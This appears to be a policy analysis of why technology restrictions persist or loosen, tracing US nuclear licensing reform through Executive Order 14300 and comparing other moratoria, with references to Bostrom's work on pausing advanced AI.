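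When an industry loses skills, a restriction can seem to still be in force after the government has loosened it. The United States simplified its nuclear licensing process in the 1990s, but many years passed before any utility used the new licence to build. Counting new reactors during those years would have missed the change, so a study of whether rules ossify has to examine the rules as well as the amount of activity.

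Nuclear power kept some of its lobby, because the owners of working reactors still had money and influence. But they cared most about running those plants cheaply, and the revised backfit rule protected them. They had less stake in the rules for new reactors. Skills are also easier to recover than this argument suggests if another country has kept them. The United Arab Emirates, for example, hired a Korean company to build its reactors.

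### Losing evidence

A regulator may insist on evidence of safety that people can get only by doing what the regulator forbids. But even without a restriction, experience would provide little evidence about very rare disasters. If accidents happen at a constant rate r per year of operation, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. A clean record over n years therefore rules out rates above roughly 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Confirming the estimate of one damaged core in 20,000 years of operation would take 60,000 years of operation without an accident, or 600 years for a hundred reactors.

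Operating experience teaches much more about common faults than about rare ones. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, for example, other plants had similar malfunctions. A halt to new designs prevents people from finding such faults in them, or learning that they have fewer than existing designs.

For AI, the closest treatment of this problem is *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where Bostrom argues that researchers can learn far more once they have the system itself to study. In the scenarios he models, the risk of catastrophe falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year while developers are working towards a very capable system. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for another year. Bostrom chose these figures for illustration. If he is right about the pattern, a pause on building such systems would also cut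 off the best evidence for lifting the pause, while a rule that let companies build systems but not release them would preserve much of that evidence.

Evidence can also lengthen a restriction. Bostrom compared decision-makers who could test a system with others who could not. In four of his eight scenarios, those who could test waited longer on average, because some tests revealed danger. A pause without evidence could therefore end too early as well as too late. The length of a pause also depends on whether officials act on test results. Those who fear blame for an accident may keep asking for more tests even after a system has passed many.

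### Postponing the decision

In a footnote to the same paper, Bostrom describes how a pause could continue indefinitely even though everyone involved intended to end it. People often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. His example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates because the water is cold. A constant discount rate could explain this hesitation only if the swimmer valued things about 50 per cent less for every minute of delay, which would be absurd in any other situation.

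A simple version of the arithmetic divides any harm or benefit by 1 + t, where t is the number of years until it arrives. Suppose that lifting a pause brings a harm of 10 immediately, in fear and political trouble, and a benefit of 15 a year later. Officials who consider lifting it today weigh a harm of 10 against a benefit of 7.5, so they wait. If they consider lifting it in five years, the harm shrinks to about 1.7 and the benefit to about 2.1, so they sincerely promise to do it then. After five years, the harm is 10 again and the benefit 7.5, so they wait again.

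Bostrom adds that something similar could happen even with consistent people. Someone who is neither old nor ill may prefer to wait decades for a safer launch. If the people in charge are always about 50 and want to wait 20 years, they will have retired by the time the 20 years have passed, and their successors will want to wait another 20.

Bostrom calls this a mechanism that "could theoretically produce" an indefinite delay, but he gives no example of it doing so. He expects competition between several developers or countries to prevent it in most circumstances. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide freedom to choose the date. Nuclear power is a poor example, because after 1978 the NRC had no applications for new plants to postpone. Air quality reviews show that an agency can keep missing a legal deadline, but the work and lawsuits that a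 new standard brings are enough to explain this.

### Pressure to loosen restrictions

An agency deals with the companies it regulates every week and hears from everyone else much less often, so it may come to adopt the companies' views. McGarity told the Senate subcommittee that industry opposes rules constantly, while the people those rules protect push back only occasionally. Under this pressure, agencies miss deadlines and protections erode. His example was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which set limits on asbestos, benzene and other hazards in its early years but, by his account, issued no important new health standard after 2001. In 2013 it proposed a silica dust standard that it expected to save nearly 700 lives a year, and he predicted that workers would wait years for it. The slow procedure helped companies in this case because the existing rules were weaker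 than the proposed one.

Elections can also loosen restrictions, since a new government can appoint people who disagree with the old rules, but Kovacs (2018), a law professor at Rutgers, argues that heavy procedure has made agencies too slow to respond to elections or changed circumstances. As a result, presidents have begun to make the important decisions themselves. A president who can lift a restriction alone could end it suddenly, without the agency weighing the evidence. If the restriction is a formal rule, the president may have to wait. A year after President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on ALARA, the agency had not finished doing so.

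Public attention also fades, which should reduce the blame officials risk by relaxing a rule. But Yackee and Yackee's data suggest that this mainly keeps agencies from writing new rules. After an explosion killed 78 coal miners in 1968 and Congress passed a mine safety law, the Bureau of Mines went from three or four proposals a year to 21 in 1971. The Bureau of Indian Affairs published 20 to 25 proposals a year in the 1970s and well under 15 in the 1980s, when Congress had largely lost interest in it. Declining attention may therefore end the tightening but leave existing requirements in place, because removing them takes a new rule that someone wants enough to write. A sunset clause, under which a rule lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, shifts this work to those who want to keep the rule. The Mercatus Center's *State Regulatory Review*, which compared the 50 states, found sunset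 clauses to be the most important policy for limiting regulation.

### Bans and licensing agencies

A ban stays in place until the legislature votes to repeal it or officials declare it over. Under a licensing agency, a company can start the process itself by applying, although the agency can still refuse or keep asking for more information.

| Reason a restriction may persist | Ban or pause | Licensing agency |
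|---|---|---|
| Unequal blame | Affects the decision to lift it | Affects every approval |
| Safety-only mission and fees | Matter only if an agency runs the ban | Matter throughout |
| Cost of changing a rule | Repeal usually needs a new law, unless the ban has an end date | Formal rules are slow to change, but staff can relax guidance |
| Groups that gain | Makers of substitutes, organised opponents | The same groups, plus companies that already have licences |
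| Lost supporters and skills | Strong | Weaker if the agency approves some projects |
| Lost evidence | Strong | Weaker if the agency approves some projects |
| Repeated postponement | Strong if officials can choose the date | Weaker, because applicants can ask for a decision |

A licensing agency that approves some projects has advantages over a ban because companies keep building and officials keep learning. It loses those advantages if companies stop applying, as happened to the NRC after 1978. Skills and evidence about new designs then declined much as they would have under a ban, while the agency kept its mission and procedures and its officials still feared blame.

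## How nuclear restrictions came to be loosened

Since 1989 the NRC, Congress and several presidents have tried to make reactors easier to license, but for most of that time utilities built almost no new ones.

### The combined licence and the 2005 subsidies

In 1989 the NRC issued a set of rules, called Part 52, that created the combined licence, the single licence that utilities later used at Vogtle and Summer. The rules also let the NRC approve a site in advance and certify a standard design for any utility to use. Opponents could contest a plant's safety before construction began, but afterwards they could request a hearing only on whether the finished plant met the criteria in its licence. Congress endorsed the arrangement in 1992, and utilities could still use the old two-step route.

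No utility applied for a combined licence until 2007, eighteen years after this easier licence became available and about two years after Congress began subsidising new reactors. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 offered a tax credit of 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first new reactors, and guarantees for loans of up to 80 per cent of a project's cost. It also offered insurance against delays caused by the NRC or by lawsuits, worth up to $500 million for each of the first two reactors. By the end of 2009 utilities had applied to build more than two dozen reactors. They were responding to the subsidies, although high natural gas prices at the time also made reactors look better.

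Gas then became cheap and electricity demand stopped growing. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors, but utilities began building only the four at Vogtle and Summer and finished only the two at Vogtle. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) repeats a think tank's count of only two plants approved under this framework since 1989, but two is the number of reactors that utilities completed.

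The owners of the other ten reactors had permission to build them but chose not to. Regulation may still have contributed, because a licensed reactor had to meet every safety requirement, and what was happening at Vogtle surely put off some owners. But quicker permission was clearly not enough without customers for the electricity.

### New instructions from Congress

In 2019 Congress passed the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write licensing rules that suit any type of reactor. The existing rules assumed a large reactor cooled by ordinary water, so a company with a different design had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for that design. The new rules, called Part 53, set safety goals and let designers show how they would meet them. The NRC finished the rules in March 2026, after more than five years of work.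 According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, Part 53 is the agency's first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989.

Congress went further in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties. The act reduced licensing fees for advanced reactors and created prizes for companies that developed them. It also told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that it committed the agency to regulating efficiently without limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. This addressed the complaint that nobody at the NRC had been held responsible for electricity that utilities never produced. The NRC adopted a new statement in January 2025, which mentions enabling civilian nuclear technology alongside safety and security.

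It is hard to tell what the new mission changed, because President Trump ordered a much larger overhaul four months later. But some of the loosening had started before he returned to office. In July 2024 the NRC proposed to exempt more of its routine decisions, such as changes to maintenance or inspection schedules, from environmental assessment. The final rule took effect in April 2026, and the National Law Review (2026) describes it as separate from Trump's programme.

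### Executive Order 14300

Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. He gave the NRC 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and 12 months on an application to keep an old one running. To enforce these deadlines, he told the agency to cap the hourly fees it could collect from applicants. He also ordered the agency to rewrite all its regulations, with proposals due within nine months and final rules by 23 November 2026. He aimed to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

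Trump opens the White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) by citing national and economic security and naming AI among the industries that reactors could power. He also calls the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk flawed, so he is making a claim about the danger of radiation as well as the need for power. But scientists had been disputing the effects of small doses for decades by 2025, whereas the demand from data centres was new.

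Trump blamed the NRC for the long halt in reactor construction. He noted that, of the reactors that were eventually finished, the government had authorised 133 by 1978 and only two since. He suggested that the agency had designed its fees and timelines to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development". But reactor orders had already collapsed after 1974, when utilities were short of money and expected to sell less electricity.

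### What the NRC finished by the deadline

A senior NRC official told reporters in May 2026 that the agency normally completes three to six rules a year and takes five to seven years on each. It then had 33 under way and hoped to complete many of them in less than two years. It had moved staff from lower-priority work and was using AI to help sort public comments.

By the deadline the NRC had finished many of the procedural changes but few of the most important ones. The table lists the main items. Most of the future dates are what the NRC expected as of 1 September, as listed in Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The table includes Part 53, although Congress had asked for it before the order.

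| Change | Status in late November 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing rules for any type of reactor (Part 53) | Final | March 2026 |
| Less assessment of aircraft strikes | Final | April 2026 |
| New fee schedule | Final | June 2026 |
| Use of test data from Energy and War Department projects | Final | October 2026 |
| Deadlines for contested hearings | Final | November 2026 |
| Narrower role for the expert advisory committee | Final unless significant objections arrive | February 2027 |
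| Quick licensing of microreactors (Part 57) | Proposed | January 2027 |
| Narrower environmental reviews | Proposed | February 2027 |
| Radiation protection without ALARA | Proposed | February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Proposed | February 2027 |
| Limits on non-lawyers representing parties at hearings | Proposed, then dropped | November 2026 |
| Arguing the merits of an objection before the NRC agrees to hear it | Proposed, then dropped | November 2026 |

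Thirteen of the proposed rules were due to become final between January and March 2027. The NRC had also missed the earlier deadline of February 2026 for publishing proposals, and most came out between April and September. In March, according to American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), the agency planned to publish 21 proposals by July. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a schedule posted that month, listed the radiation proposal for 30 April, but it came out on 15 July. The proposal on environmental reviews was also about three months late.

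In May the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some final rules would miss the deadline. He blamed the time needed to process public comments and for review by the White House, which Trump himself had made compulsory for the NRC in a separate order in February 2025. In September, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Nieh expected the work to last "well into next year".

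The sprint shows that an agency can loosen its rules despite slow procedure. The NRC finalized its rule on hearings about eight months after proposing it. But it needed a president who made the rewrite a priority and staff it could move from other work. Even then, the hardest rules were still unfinished. Opponents can also challenge the final rules in court, as the Union of Concerned Scientists did with the backfit rule.

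The hearings rule sets separate timetables for three kinds of case. The NRC expects hearings on a new reactor to take up to about thirteen and a half months, and hearings on simple licence changes less than six months. According to the National Law Review (2026), opponents still have the same right to take part, but they must now identify the legal requirement they think an applicant has failed to meet.

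In February 2026 the NRC also stopped work on three proposed rules that would have tightened security for spent fuel and a future underground repository, partly because Trump's order had changed its priorities. At least one of the proposals dated from 2007, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026), so the agency can be slow to tighten rules as well as to loosen them.

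The NRC has also added sunset clauses to some of its rules. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* reports that several existing regulations will expire on 8 January 2027, and that certain future rules will have a conditional expiry date within five years.

### Replacing ALARA

The most disputed proposal concerns radiation. The NRC wants to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", which would require plants and hospitals to take specified precautions that become stricter as workers' expected doses rise. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reports that the dose limits would stay at 100 millirem a year for the public and 5,000 for workers. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

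Supporters of the change say the old rule was too open-ended. A nuclear consultant told McDermott that ALARA had given regulators a "moving target", and Nieh said the NRC was only "removing the ambiguity". The agency expects doses to stay far below the limits, partly because areas with more radiation are slower and more expensive to work in.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that the proposal would loosen the NRC's standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year, calculated for a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary. He thought the agency should improve ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), which already lets plants weigh cost against dose. Katy Huff, who ran nuclear policy at the Energy Department under President Biden, agreed that the rule needed to be clearer but had expected the NRC to define "reasonably" and keep the rest.

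Kathryn Higley, president of a council that Congress chartered to give advice on radiation, said ALARA can do harm. A worker in full protective clothing and a respirator moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which can be more dangerous than the small dose avoided. But she also worried about what would be left if ALARA were dropped. The American limit for workers is 5,000 millirem a year, and an international commission recommends an average of 2,000. The NRC once decided it did not need to match the stricter figure because workers, with ALARA in force, were already receiving less than that. Dropping ALARA would remove one of the reasons for leaving the limit high.

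### Permits, restarts and test reactors

In 2024 TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. By May 2026 the NRC had granted the construction permit, the first for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, according to POWER. TerraPower applied more than a year before Trump's order and used the old two-step route, so it still needs an operating licence. But its engineers used a method of choosing which accidents to design for that the NRC later included in Part 53.

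The NRC has done more for existing reactors. In the year after the order, it renewed 18 operating licences, covering about 17 gigawatts, and finished one review in under 12 months, its fastest of that kind. For the first time, it also approved restarting a reactor that was being decommissioned, Palisades in Michigan, which its previous owner had closed in 2022.

Technology companies want to reopen other closed reactors. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019. In 2025 Google made a similar deal for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, closed in 2020. The owners had made these closures because they could not sell the electricity at a high enough price, not because the NRC had ordered them to. Technology companies will now pay enough because they need electricity for data centres.

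Developers have moved fastest where they could avoid NRC licensing. In a separate order in 2025, Trump told the Energy Department to have three test reactors running outside its laboratories by 4 July 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), an enthusiastic post, counts four new designs that had achieved a chain reaction by that date and seven by November. Five of the seven were in Energy Department programmes for private companies, and two were experiments at a federal site in Nevada. These were brief physics tests, and none of the reactors had yet produced sustained power.

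The NRC's October rule connects this route to commercial licensing by letting a company reuse the test results in its application. The company must still show that it meets the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Repeals of state and national bans

Federal law reserves the regulation of radiation safety for the NRC, so several American states banned new reactors on economic grounds in the 1970s and 1980s. California's 1976 law forbids new reactors until the federal government has approved a proven way to permanently dispose of high-level nuclear waste. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that the state was worried about the cost of waste that could not be permanently disposed of.

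| Place | Restriction | When legislators relaxed it | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1976, no new reactors until there is a solution for waste | Still in force, but in 2022 they let the Diablo Canyon plant run until 2030 | Reliable supply, lower emissions |
| Wisconsin | 1983, similar condition | 2016 | Low-carbon electricity, more choice for utilities |
| Kentucky | 1984, similar condition | 2017 | Jobs, alternatives to coal |
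| Illinois | 1987, similar condition | 2023 for small reactors, 2025 for large ones | Clean electricity, rising demand |
| Sweden | 1980, decision to close all reactors by 2010 | 2010, and further in 2023 | Climate, rising demand |
| Italy | 1987, vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl | 2009, reversed by voters in 2011 | Cost and security of energy |
| Belgium | 2003, no new reactors and closure of old ones by 2025 | 2025 | Security of supply, climate |

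The state laws set a condition for ending their bans, but the states had no power to meet it, so the bans could last as long as ones with no such condition. The federal government still has no permanent repository for high-level nuclear waste, so the condition in California's law remains unmet after fifty years. Wisconsin, Kentucky and Illinois ended their bans by changing the law.

The timing of these changes follows the need for electricity. Belgium decided to keep its two newest reactors in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and gas prices soared, and abolished its phase-out three years later. Illinois allowed large reactors when data centres and factories were expected to raise demand. None of the reasons in the table is a finding that reactors had become safer, though supporters of repeal often said that new designs were, and decades without another serious American accident probably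 made the votes easier. Some of the world's richest companies now stand to gain from looser nuclear restrictions, and they know what the restrictions deny them and can lobby for it.

Repeal has not brought quick results. Swedish companies were allowed to replace old reactors from 2010 but had built none by 2023, when parliament removed the limits on the number and location of reactors. Belgium closed two more reactors within months of abolishing its phase-out law. Wisconsin has allowed new reactors since 2016, but nobody has built one there.

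Loosening can also be undone, as happened in Italy. The government passed a law in 2009 to bring nuclear power back, but in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, about 94 per cent of voters in a referendum rejected the policy. The cabinet approved a new bill in 2025, again citing energy costs and security.

### Whether the loosening goes too far

Officials who loosen rules because they need electricity may go further than the safety evidence supports. Critics of the current programme worry more about whether the NRC will still be able to find a dangerous mistake than about any single rule.

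The NRC has been losing experienced people. The law firm Morgan Lewis describes an "unprecedented number of vacancies" among senior staff in 2025. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most experienced people had left and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". Trump's order allows the number of staff who license new reactors to grow, and the NRC has opened an office for advanced reactors. But the agency is trying to rewrite most of its rules and shorten its reviews at the same time, and both depend on people who know which of the old requirements matter.

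In November the NRC issued a rule narrowing the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who comment on applications. In the 1960s the committee had pressed the AEC about what would happen if a large reactor's core melted. Under the new rule it would concentrate on safety questions that are "novel or noteworthy", and the NRC would no longer have to send it applications for licence renewals. The committee would also stop regularly reviewing the agency's safety research and lose its power to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days, though the NRC could still ask it for particular studies. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December.

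The NRC says that limiting the committee's reviews to novel questions will focus its expertise where it matters most, and the committee's chairman supports the rule. The expected saving is less than $400,000 a year, so the case for the rule depends on saving time. The limit makes sense for a familiar design, but it could miss known problems like the one in the Three Mile Island accident, which involved an ordinary valve of a kind that had already stuck at other plants.

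Critics also doubt the agency's independence. Trump dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025, and the White House must now approve important rules before the NRC can issue them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the agency. Nieh rejected this, saying that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other executive agencies do, but makes its own regulatory decisions. He also said that the agency would spend more than 18 months on an application if safety required it.

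The NRC received 136 comments on the rule about test data, some from the Oregon Department of Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, who feared that it would rely on other departments' judgement. In response, it added a passage stating that applicants must still meet all its safety requirements. It has conceded less on licence renewals. Staff now often write a short environmental assessment instead of a full impact statement, and Nieh acknowledged that the public gets no draft to comment on and no meeting. Anyone who objects must use the formal hearing process.

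Some supporters of nuclear power share the concern. In testimony to Congress, Judi Greenwald, who runs the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, praised the NRC's progress but also stressed the need to protect public trust (Greenwald, 2026). In June her group asked the commissioners to discuss the rewrite at a public meeting. Companies that plan to run reactors for sixty years have good reason to want rules that the next president will not throw out. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, but the NRC would need a new rulemaking to restore the requirements it has removed.

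## Other technology moratoria: which were lifted and which stayed

Nobody announced the long stop in American reactor building as a pause, but scientists and governments have announced pauses on several other technologies. Comparing these pauses may help explain why some ended. Barnett divided them into those that ended quickly and those that became bans, but several of his examples don't fit this division well.

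### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, usually copying the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al.) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. The first could give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The halt would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules spreading.

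The signatories worked in the field and admitted that they had little evidence of actual danger. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to do the work needed to end the halt by setting up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975. Many scientists protested, but all observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

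The meeting took place on schedule in February 1975, at Asilomar in California. Participants agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, and in June 1976 the NIH turned that agreement into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and still forbade a few kinds of experiment.

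Much of the evidence for relaxing the guidelines came after the halt. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria in a maximum-containment laboratory and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. This was one of the experiments the 1974 letter had asked scientists to put off, so a continued halt would have prevented a test that helped show it was safe. The NIH lowered its containment requirements in late 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most of the work. It still requires special approval for some experiments that would make microbes resistant to useful drugs, which was one of the original worries.

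The NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines were conditions on grants, so the agency could revise them without a new law. In 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed. If one had, loosening the rules would probably have taken longer.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments make a pathogen more dangerous, often to learn how it might cause a pandemic. After two groups made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that the American government began a wider pause in October 2014. That summer, workers at a federal laboratory may have been exposed to live anthrax, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom.

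The U.S. government paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). Agency heads could make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for expert advice and three more for writing the policy, and aimed to finish within a year.

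The NIH lifted its pause on funding gain-of-function research in December 2017, after more than three years. The new policy required a special review before the health department funded work expected to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus. Only a handful of projects went through this review, and critics thought the policy's definition excluded too much risky research.

The Covid-19 pandemic, and the dispute over whether it began in a laboratory, then pushed policy towards restriction. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials replaced that policy, and set a 120-day deadline for the replacement. Barnett lists the 2014 halt among those that ended quickly, but it lasted about four times as long as planned, and the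 government started another pause less than eight years after ending it.

His remaining example of a short halt involved a single company. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration told 23andMe to stop selling its genetic health tests until it had shown they were accurate. The agency lifted the restriction in stages, clearing one test in 2015 and a group of others in 2017.

### Nuclear tests

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests broke down before the treaty that Barnett says made it permanent. Fallout had alarmed the public in many countries, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped all testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. President Eisenhower had offered to stop for one year, renewable if the countries made progress on inspection. At the end of 1959 he said the United States was free to resume, though it didn't do so at once. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September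 1961 and the United States two weeks later. That October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was narrower than the moratorium because it allowed underground tests. These tests released much less fallout, which was the public's main objection. They also let the military go on developing weapons, which probably made the treaty easier to accept.

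A later halt fits Barnett's argument better. In 1992 Congress stopped American nuclear tests for nine months, after which it would have allowed a limited number. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993, and it lasted more than thirty years. The Cold War had ended, and weapons laboratories received large budgets to maintain the bombs using computer simulations and other experiments, so they had less reason to demand tests.

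### Whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that sets catch limits, voted 25 to 7 to reduce commercial catches to zero from the 1985–86 season. Whalers had severely depleted several species, and scientists disagreed about safe catch levels for the others. The decision called for the commission to assess, by 1990 at the latest, how the halt had affected whale numbers and to consider setting other limits.

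Scientists designed a formula for catch limits that allowed for uncertainty about whale numbers, and the International Whaling Commission accepted it in 1994. But the commission refused to use the formula until members had agreed on a system of inspection, and talks on inspection later collapsed. Changing the zero catch limit takes a three-quarters majority, which supporters of whaling have never come near.

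Many members of the International Whaling Commission now oppose whaling mainly because they think it is cruel or that whales should be left alone, rather than out of fear for whale numbers. For some species, the moratorium has therefore outlasted much of its original reason. Whether that counts as ossification depends on whether one accepts the new reasons. The countries most interested in whaling have found ways around the ban. Norway formally objected in 1982 and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

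### Editing human embryos

Human germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that children can inherit. No single moratorium covers it, but dozens of countries forbid using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, some of them under laws from the 1990s. In 2015, after a cheap and precise editing method arrived, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Laboratory work can resolve the safety questions, but nobody has the job of deciding when society broadly agrees.

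The American restriction on heritable embryo editing works like a sunset clause, because it lapses unless Congress renews it each year. Since December 2015, Congress has included a provision in the Food and Drug Administration's annual budget that bars the agency from considering any trial of such editing. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the provision out, but the full committee soon put it back. Renewal takes little effort, because supporters need only copy a paragraph into a bill that Congress must pass anyway.

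In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison. Scientists widely condemned the experiment, partly because he hadn't produced the change he intended. Editing can still cause unplanned damage to DNA, so the safety reason for the ban remains strong. Demand for editing is also limited, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have embryos tested and choose one without it.

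### Supersonic flight over land

The Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, mainly because of sonic booms. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for months to see how residents would react, and about a quarter said they couldn't learn to live with the noise. The rule had no end date and set no conditions for lifting the ban. It also limited speed instead of noise, so even a quiet supersonic aircraft could not have flown commercially over land.

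For decades hardly anyone pressed to lift the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and Concorde, the only foreign one to reach American airports, flew mostly over oceans. In the 2010s new companies began designing supersonic aircraft, and in January 2025 one of them, Boom, flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban within 180 days and to write a noise standard. The ban probably did little harm while nobody had a supersonic aircraft to sell, but it also gave investors less reason to fund one.

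### Germany's three-month moratorium

Barnett cites Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium as a temporary pause that became permanent, but the German parliament had already decided in 2002 to phase out nuclear power.

In April 2002, under a government of Social Democrats and Greens, Germany's parliament banned new reactors and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still produce. These allowances corresponded to an average working life of 32 years, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, a history by BASE, the federal office responsible for nuclear waste. Companies could transfer allowances between plants, and the law set no closing dates. The government elected in 2009 wanted reactors to run longer while the country built up renewable energy. In December 2010 parliament extended their lives by 12 years on average but kept the ban on new ones. Under this law the last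 reactor would have closed by 2036, according to the broadcaster DW.

Three days after the Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel said she would suspend for three months the recent extension of German reactors' operating lives, which had relaxed the country's nuclear phase-out. According to a transcript the federal government published in April (Bundesregierung 2011), she repeated that the pause concerned the extension. A strict return to the 2002 allowances would have closed only two reactors immediately, but on 15 March the federal and state governments agreed to shut the seven oldest reactors during a safety review and keep an eighth, Krümmel, closed. Two of the seven were already out of service, so the decision stopped five working reactors.

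The legal basis for Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium was weak. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, advised in *„Moratorium“ der Verlängerung der Laufzeit von Kernkraftwerken* (2011) that a government could not suspend an act of parliament alone. State authorities instead used a clause that let them close a plant temporarily if its radiation might endanger people. The service thought this possible in principle, but only if the authorities examined each plant and proved the danger. The Social Democrats offered to help pass a shutdown law the following week, but Merkel declined. A court later found that the state of Hesse had closed the two Biblis reactors unlawfully, and the highest administrative court upheld the finding, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*.

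The Reactor Safety Commission, a group of expert advisers, examined all 17 reactors in two months, and its findings were fairly reassuring. According to the Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*, the commission considered a tsunami like Japan's practically impossible in Germany and found that German plants had better-protected emergency power. It did not find that older plants were consistently weaker, because owners had added emergency systems to some of them. But the commission warned that it had too little time to grade every plant reliably. According to the Umweltbundesamt's *RSK publishes safety review report*, it made no recommendation on whether to close the seven oldest plants permanently.

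The government closed the plants anyway. In *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft*, a speech to parliament on 9 June, Merkel (2011) said Fukushima had shown her that estimates of very small risks could be wrong even in a technologically advanced country. The question, she said, was not whether the same earthquake or tsunami could strike Germany. A review of German plants could hardly have answered her worry, because it would have relied on the same kind of estimates. A separate ethics commission had advised that Germany could give up nuclear power within ten years.

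Merkel had political reasons too. Two weeks after she announced the moratorium, her party lost power in the state of Baden-Württemberg after almost six decades, and the Greens led the new government there. The Greens and Social Democrats had opposed the extension from the start, so she could count on a large majority in parliament to end it.

The three-month moratorium ran out in June, and the eight reactors stayed off. The new law took effect on 6 August. It cancelled the extension, restored the 2002 allowances, ended the licences of the eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

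Barnett is right about those eight reactors. Officials described their shutdown as temporary, but it became permanent even though the review had not found the plants dangerous. His example works less well for the phase-out as a whole. The three newest reactors opened in 1988 and 1989, so 32-year lives would have ended in 2020 and 2021, slightly before the dates in the 2011 law. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) treated the phase-out as a decision that parliament had made in 2002. It held that parliament could respond to Fukushima "even without any new findings as to dangers". But it ruled that the fixed dates unfairly prevented two companies from using much of their 2002 allowances, so for them the new law was stricter than the old one. The government later agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion.

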